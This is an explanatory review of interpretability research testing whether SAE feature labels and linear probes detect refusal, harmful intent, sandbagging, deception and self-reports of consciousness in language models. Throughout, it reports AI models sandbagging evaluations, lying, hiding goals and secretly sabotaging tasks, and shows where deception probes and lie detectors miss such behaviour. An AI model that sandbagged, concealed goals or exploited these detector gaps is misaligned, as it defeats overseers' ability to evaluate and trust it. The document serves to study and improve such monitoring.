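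Kazei trained a linear probe to predict, from the activations just before the answer, whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei then ranked 32,768 SAE features in three ways, by passing the probe's direction through the SAE's encoder, by comparing that direction with each feature's decoder direction, and by comparing each feature's activation on refusals and wrong answers. Only feature 2191 was in the top eight of all three rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent, because two of them use the same probe and all three use the same questions.

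Feature 2191 was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Counting only refusals and wrong answers, the model refused in

$$\frac{147}{147+0.49\times402}\approx 43\%$$

of the cases where the feature was active. Including the correct answers could only lower this figure. As a detector of refusals, then, the feature would catch every refusal on these questions, but more than half of its alarms would be false unless a higher threshold removed them.

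The feature's decoder direction points towards tokens for "as" in English and Chinese. Kazei tested its effect on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding the direction once, at the last token of the prompt. The model's most likely first word was a refusal opener in none of the 30 cases before the addition and in all of them after it. Random directions of the same size had no comparable effect at strengths up to the length of the activation vector.

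But only about a third of the full answers were refusals. In the rest, the model began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then stated a fact, usually wrongly. Making the model begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate, so the label "starts the answer with 'As'" fits the results better than "refusal". A researcher who counted only first words would have reported complete success for the "refusal" label. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying whole answers.

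Kazei describes refusal in this model as a set of features for polite and official language, one of which writes the opening word. Only that feature, 2191, has had a full causal test. The feature that best separated refusals from wrong answers, labelled as hedging about the present moment, has not had one. A feature for apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction never made an answer begin with "Sorry" or "Oops". The names of the other features come from the words their directions point towards. If those names are wrong, the account of refusal as a polite register fails, but the finding about the opening word would still hold. The SAE also explained only half the variance in these activations, so it could have missed other features that matter.

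When Kazei weakened the refusals, the model mostly gave wrong answers. It had evidently not been holding back answers that it knew.

### Steering a model out of sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can, for instance to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. A small forum study tested whether steering could undo sandbagging in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had noticed a feature in Goodfire's SAE automatically labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which sounds like a definition of sandbagging.

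The sandbagging experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security from WMDP, a test of potentially dangerous knowledge. Llama answered 58.6% correctly with an ordinary system prompt and 15.6% when instructed to sandbag. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so the model must often have recognised the right answer and avoided it.

The researchers chose 15 features by hand, including ones related to deception, awareness of being evaluated, expertise and truthfulness, and some unrelated ones. They steered with each feature at strengths of ±0.5 and ±1 and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

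$$R=\frac{a_{\text{steered}}-15.6\%}{58.6\%-15.6\%}$$

Some features related to sandbagging and evaluation awareness recovered about as much accuracy as features related to expertise or truthfulness, and more than unrelated features did. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also helped, which the researchers could not explain, and a feature labelled as emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect at any strength. With 60 combinations of feature and strength, a few surprising results in either direction are to be expected.

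$R$ can rise even when steering only disrupts the model. If steering makes the model stop following the instruction and answer at random, its accuracy rises to 25% and $R$ is 22%. The researchers also left out invalid answers, which can raise $R$ further. Suppose steering turns 600 of the 1,000 answers into gibberish and the model gets 160 of the other 400 right. Its accuracy on valid answers is 40%, so $R$ is 57%, although it gets hardly more questions right than it did while sandbagging. In reply to a comment, the researchers wrote that only 1% to 2% of answers were refusals, but that leaving out gibberish did change the results.

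The researchers thought that steering with features seemed less effective than adding random noise to a model, which had restored hidden abilities in earlier work. Since noise can do this without any label, recovered accuracy is weak evidence that a feature's label is right. A sentence telling the model that it was in deployment, not an evaluation, also restored accuracy. The researchers doubt that this would work on a model that sandbags competently for its own reasons, and they acknowledge that a system prompt is unlikely to produce authentic sandbagging.

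A wrong label may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do. If steering restores accuracy to well above the guessing rate, the model had the knowledge, whatever the feature represents. But the label does matter to someone who wants to detect sandbagging by watching the feature. They would need evidence that the feature is active when a model sandbags and inactive when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

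### "Deception" features and claims of experience

Berg and colleagues used Goodfire's labels to support a much larger claim. They asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what subjective experience, if any, was present. The models reported experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as a topic, the models other than Claude 4 Opus almost never did. Claude 4 Opus often reported experience after the history prompt and always did with no preceding prompt.

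These reports could be role-play. To test this, the team selected six features in Llama 3.3 70B whose labels concern deception or role-play, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focusing prompt, they asked Llama whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they steered two to four of the features together, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

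Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims to have experiences were role-play, turning up these features should have produced more such claims. It produced fewer, so they suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They do not conclude that the models are conscious.

The argument holds only if the labels describe what the features do to Llama's answers, and the evidence for that is mixed. The feature labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" was usually more active for the impostors in *Among Us*, but turning the "tactical deception" feature fully up or down did not stop Llama from lying in the Secret Agenda game.

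#### The truthfulness check

To test the labels, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. Truthfulness was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 categories the team could compare. They conclude that the features may affect honesty in general.

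This check is sensible because TruthfulQA has known answers, unlike claims of consciousness. The result supports the labels to some extent, but an unrelated feature could also have lowered the truthfulness score. For example, O'Brien and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B's TruthfulQA score fall from 69% to 24% when they clamped a refusal feature to 3. Goodfire reports a similar drop in accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B with its own SAE. When the company steered the model to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda Galaxy, most facts were correct at a strength of 0.6, but many were wrong at 1.

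Berg and colleagues stayed below 1 for each feature, but they steered several at once. If the features' directions have equal length and are at right angles, setting $k$ of them to strength $s$ moves the activations as far as one feature at strength

$$s\sqrt{k}$$

Four features at 0.5 therefore add up to a step of size 1, the strength at which the pirate made many errors. Damage alone could explain the difference between turning the features up and turning them down only if it was worse in one direction. This happened with Qwen's disclaimer feature, which ruined far more answers at +500 than at −500.

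The paper's text gives no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model, so it is unclear whether turning the features down made Llama more truthful than it was without steering, or only more truthful than it was with the features turned up. The paper also does not report steering with unrelated features at the same strengths. TruthfulQA does not separate lies from mistakes. A model that repeats a popular myth may simply have learned it, but the automated judge had to label each answer truthful or deceptive.

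#### Other readings of the result

Llama's answers with the features turned up suggest another explanation, that the features may promote words about pretence. In one answer, it called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". In another, it said "My words are a fabrication of awareness." When a model is describing its own consciousness, such words naturally lead to a denial, whether or not the model is being honest.

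The features might also help to keep Llama in its trained role as an assistant, which includes denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues considered a related possibility, that turning the features down makes the model generally less likely to avoid what it was trained to avoid. They steered the model on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, with 20 trials for each, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Most averages stayed close to 1 whether the features were turned down or up, and they reported no systematic effect. However, toxic content averaged 1.00 with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up. The test can't rule out a change specific to statements about the model itself.

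A second control has a similar limit. After the other three prompts, Llama never claimed experience at either setting, which the team take as evidence that the effect is specific to self-focused processing. But the self-focusing prompt also tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", which discourages it from describing itself as a program. So steering might change the answer only when the prompt has already made a first-person claim likely.

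The 2026 survey *the state of ai consciousness research* accepts that the result counts against the simplest explanation, that the model tells users what they want to hear. It adds that turning down deception features may only bring out a habit, learned from human writing, of claiming to be conscious. Berg and colleagues similarly note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, so role-play features would not be involved. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every label is correct.

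The same survey, which grew out of a talk by Berg, describes unpublished follow-up work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street. They amplified features related to sincerity while two copies of Llama talked to each other, and the conversations moved towards the models' own consciousness. Amplifying features for sycophancy and agreeableness did not have this effect. The comparison is useful, but its interpretation again depends on whether the labels are correct, in this case those for "sincerity".

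*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses a more basic limit of steering self-reports, using a study that took its steering direction from the difference between answers that affirm consciousness and answers that deny it. Steering along that direction shows that the report depends on whatever in the model produces such reports, but not that it depends on the state it describes. The criticism doesn't apply directly to Berg and colleagues, who constructed their directions differently. But their experiment has the same limit if the features affect how Llama talks about itself rather than how honest it is.

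To distinguish between these explanations, the team could ask the steered model about experiences it has not had, such as eating breakfast that morning. Llama should deny these experiences if turning the features down makes it honest, but it might claim them if the steering brings out human habits of speech. The team could also ask the same questions while steering unrelated features that move the activations equally far.

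### Repeating the Llama studies

The sandbagging study and Berg and colleagues' study both found features by label and steered the model through an interface that Goodfire retired in February 2026. Berg and colleagues identify their six features by label, so someone repeating the experiment with the unlabelled SAE would have to work out which features had those labels and convert the interface's steering strengths into actual changes in the model's activations. When Goodfire released the interface, it said that it had improved its steering method and would publish the details later.

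A close replication is therefore harder, but researchers can still test the conclusion by relabelling the features from a wide range of texts. Before asking the model about consciousness, they could choose deception features by their effect on lies that can be checked. If these features changed Llama's claims about consciousness in the same direction, the result would no longer depend on Goodfire's labels.

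## Comparing labelled features with linear probes

If a feature labelled "harmful intent" stays inactive on a harmful request, either the model did not represent the harm or it did and the feature missed it. A linear probe on the same activations helps distinguish these cases. If the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones and the feature does not, the information was in the activations and the label is too broad. A failed probe is less informative, since the model might represent the concept in a way that no linear classifier can read.

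### Formulas for the classifiers and their score

A dense probe uses every number in the activation vector. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to fit the labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. A single-feature probe uses only the activation of one SAE feature, and a $k$-sparse probe uses a small set $I$ of $k$ features:

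$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\big(a\,f_i(\mathbf{x})+b\big),\qquad p_I(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in I}a_i\,f_i(\mathbf{x})+b\Big)$$

To choose the set, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, take the $k$ features with the largest value of

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_1}f_i(\mathbf{x})-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_0}f_i(\mathbf{x})\right|$$

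where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training examples with and without the concept.

Most of the studies below compare classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Ties count as half, which matters for SAE features because they are zero on most texts. If we record only whether a feature is active, its AUROC is $\tfrac12(1+r-q)$, where $r$ is the share of texts with the concept on which it is active and $q$ is the share of texts without the concept on which it is active. For example, a feature that is active on 40% of harmful requests and on no harmless ones has perfect specificity, but its AUROC is only 0.7.

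On a single token, a threshold on a feature's activation is equivalent to a threshold on $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so a single-feature probe is also a linear classifier, with a direction that SAE training has fixed. A dense probe can use any direction, including that one, so it should do at least as well on texts like its training examples. The comparison is more interesting on out-of-distribution texts, where a dense probe could do worse if it has relied on accidental differences between its training sets.

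### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues compared labelled features with linear probes in the same research update that recommended frequency-weighted label scores. They used layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to try to detect requests for harmful help. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model past its safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also placed some harmful texts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words, so that alarming vocabulary alone would not show whether a request was harmful. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent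 from the training data.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training set. The team picked the best-performing feature regardless of its label, so a feature labelled "harmful intent" in the same SAE could not have done better.

A handful of features together did much better. The update's summary says about 20 were enough to fit the training data, while its results section says five or more largely closed the gap. These sparse probes also worked on new examples of the same kind, but lost more accuracy than the dense probe out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to use.

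Part of the SAE's shortfall came from its training data. Google had trained the public SAEs on activations from the chat model as it processed web text rather than its own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single feature then performed almost as well as the probe in some tests. Neither retraining from scratch on conversations nor adding the harmful requests to the fine-tuning data made much further difference.

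Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of the original activations. With the public SAE, this lowered performance by less than 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 out of distribution. With a fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution drop was 0.039. The reconstruction kept enough information to classify familiar requests but lost some that mattered for unfamiliar ones. No selection of SAE features can recover that information.

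The SAE helped improve the dense probe by exposing a flaw in the training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two training sets seemed to be active on question marks. The team then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the dense probe would presumably have relied on the same difference, and the team might not have noticed. Someone looking for safety features might also have mislabelled this one "harmless request" because it separated the sets so well.

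### Explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the SAE did worse, and suspect that more than one applies:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. It may also be a vague concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the data, though it is then surprising that the dense probe generalised so well.
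- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts impurely, or have no features for some of them.
- It may have features for accidental patterns that are just as good as its features for real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

Better SAE training could fix impure or missing features, but it would not help if the concept is too complex for a few features to represent.

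On the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the results reveal little about the quality of SAEs, because even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes might not generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

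Another participant suggested that the model may have its own concept, which correlates at 0.98 with what people mean by harmful intent. Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour might then learn more from the SAE feature than from the probe. This is a reasonable defence of the SAE but not of the label, because a feature for the model's own concept would still miss some requests that people call harmful.

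### Over a hundred tasks and 500 labels

Harmful intent might be an unusually hard concept for SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on a wider range of concepts. They used 113 classification tasks, from judging grammar to recognising front-page headlines, mostly in Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would improve results if the practitioner always chose the method that scored best on validation data. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

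On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. For example, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it was inactive on the French for "living room". The description is accurate for English text but doesn't mention that the feature is limited to English.

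Another feature detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed the best feature for detecting Italian subjects.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested labels more directly in *AXBENCH*. They sampled 500 feature labels for each of four layers in the Gemma 2 models and had GPT-4o mini write texts about the concept in each label. The test texts also included difficult negatives, which used related words in a different sense. If the labels are right, each feature should activate on the texts written from its own label.

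| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the mean activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Dense linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that the label belongs to | 0.695 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples closed most of the gap to the dense probe:

$$\frac{0.917-0.695}{0.940-0.695}\approx 91\%$$

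The SAE seems to have had a useful feature for most of these concepts, but it often wasn't the one whose label matched the concept. Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor scores partly on the labelling process, which they say favours individual tokens over abstract ideas.

The 91% may be too high. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma itself wrote the ordinary negatives, so a method given labelled examples could score well partly by recognising which model wrote each text. The high score for word counts also suggests the task was fairly easy. Neither point explains why the features did so badly on texts written to match their own labels.

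### The case for SAEs

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), did find a small advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They trained the classifier on each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so that a brief signal in a long prompt would still count. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the comparison probe used the highest value of each raw activation dimension, which works poorly because single dimensions rarely correspond to concepts.

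The researchers tested feature maxima themselves on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes using these maxima beat baselines that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from the whole prompt. The researchers did not have Anthropic's biology data, so the SAE probes' advantage may be real on that data.

SAE features may also be better than probes for steering. Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from a few prompts per concept, and found them harder to interpret and less effective for steering than SAE features. On AxBench's steering scale from 0 to 2, dense probe directions averaged 0.098 and labelled SAE features 0.165. But the difference between class means, a direction also computed from labelled data, scored 0.239. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting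 deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together.

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they do not need labelled examples. A probe can detect only what someone has thought of and collected data for, whereas an SAE can reveal something unexpected, like the question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. On examples with wrong labels, this feature outperformed logistic regression trained on the dataset, probably because the SAE was not trained on those labels.

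However, simpler methods could have found the same errors. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, which contrasts human and AI writing, the best SAE features showed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Running an ordinary probe over web text and reading the highest-scoring passages showed this too.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems and sees more value in cases where no available data isolates the process of interest. For example, a model that says what it believes and a model that says what its user believes may give the same answers on all the available training data, so a probe could not learn the difference. Someone who understands the model's features might be able to tell the two models apart. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers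 put enough effort into the data.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that linear probes also fail when a model represents more factors than it has dimensions and familiar factors occur in new combinations. It recommends improving sparse coding instead of returning to probes.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive, then presented it with factual statements as its own replies. They trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not just learn whether the finished statement was true.

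Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on insider trading and sandbagging. Apollo also tried probes on SAE features, but Smith and colleagues report that these did worse than linear probes on the activations.

Apollo reported as its headline result that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, the corrected figures imply about 14 false alarms for every lie caught. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

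Performance can fall much further on other kinds of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with Apollo's default instructions and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the lowest-scoring dataset, it usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

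Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets.

| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a lie about insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.936 |
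| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column used only the 100 directions along which activations varied most in the role-play data. Even those directions held enough information to detect the other kinds of lie, but the probe trained on role-play combined them in a way that did not transfer.

Descriptions based on extreme examples helped with this problem. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 directions using the eight texts at either end of it, then rate how well the direction would generalise. A probe limited to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider trading reports, up from 0.706, though the score on sandbagging rose only to 0.662. They tested one model and did not check whether the descriptions matched the directions' effects. Still, such descriptions can evidently help researchers choose between directions, even if some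 of the descriptions are wrong.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) makes the most direct comparison of dense and sparse deception detection, using activations from Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features. The test data comes from Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of several kinds of lie. The first two columns of scores are for logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples from a different dataset. The last two are for probes trained on half of each test dataset, using activations recorded after the model was asked whether it had been deceptive.

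| Lie | Dense | SAE | Dense, same data | SAE, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Three of the four pairs of scores in the first two columns are near or below chance, so their similarity is not much of a success for the SAE. The last two columns are better evidence that its features, taken together, retain most of the information about lying.

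### What a "deception" probe detects

A probe is named after its training labels, and the name can mislead much as a feature's can. In Apollo's method, the label is the instruction the model received. Calling the result a deception probe assumes that the instruction changes the model's intentions and that the probe responds to this change.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. This may be right, but performance would also depend heavily on the instructions if the probes were responding to their wording.

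The researchers' default probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions allowed it to leave out damaging information about an aircraft. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. If so, "departing from the assigned role" would describe what the probe detected here better than "deception" would.

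The labels can also be wrong. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies in 12 settings, and about 25% of their original labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information. They fine-tuned whole language models as detectors instead of using linear probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on one kind of lie about lacking an ability helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Some features in the concealment study similarly responded to stock phrases.

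A well-trained probe may also read information that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

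Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and the answers did not become more accurate. For these features, the label "favours answering True" would fit the results better than "truth".

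### Lie detectors and sabotage probes in 2026

A lie detector is hard to test without knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The team then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models knew what they were hiding.

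Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the original models told when prompted. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

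*Telling FIBS* reports better results than the earlier study, using far more training data. Its 163,016 transcripts cover 28 kinds of source, and its probes range from linear classifiers to small transformers. The team tested the most flexible probe on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The probe detected false denials of a hidden goal with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The lowest score was 0.63, for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. AUROC is a more lenient measure than balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the improvement over the earlier study is hard to measure. Comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a falsehood worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

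Probes trained on the same data were good at detecting sabotage. In two sets of simulated tasks where an AI agent secretly pursued a second goal, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models that monitored only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost much more to run. The probes' performance on the first set was still improving when the team ran out of training data.

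*Telling FIBS* also describes its probes as detecting "knowing falsehoods", a narrower label than "deception" that covers only statements the model believes to be false. In one experiment, the team trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe detected the denial with an AUROC of 0.997 when the user was a business customer, but only 0.75 when the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally. The team suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, the probe detects what its name describes, but an auditor who talked to the model only as a free user would still miss the hidden goal.
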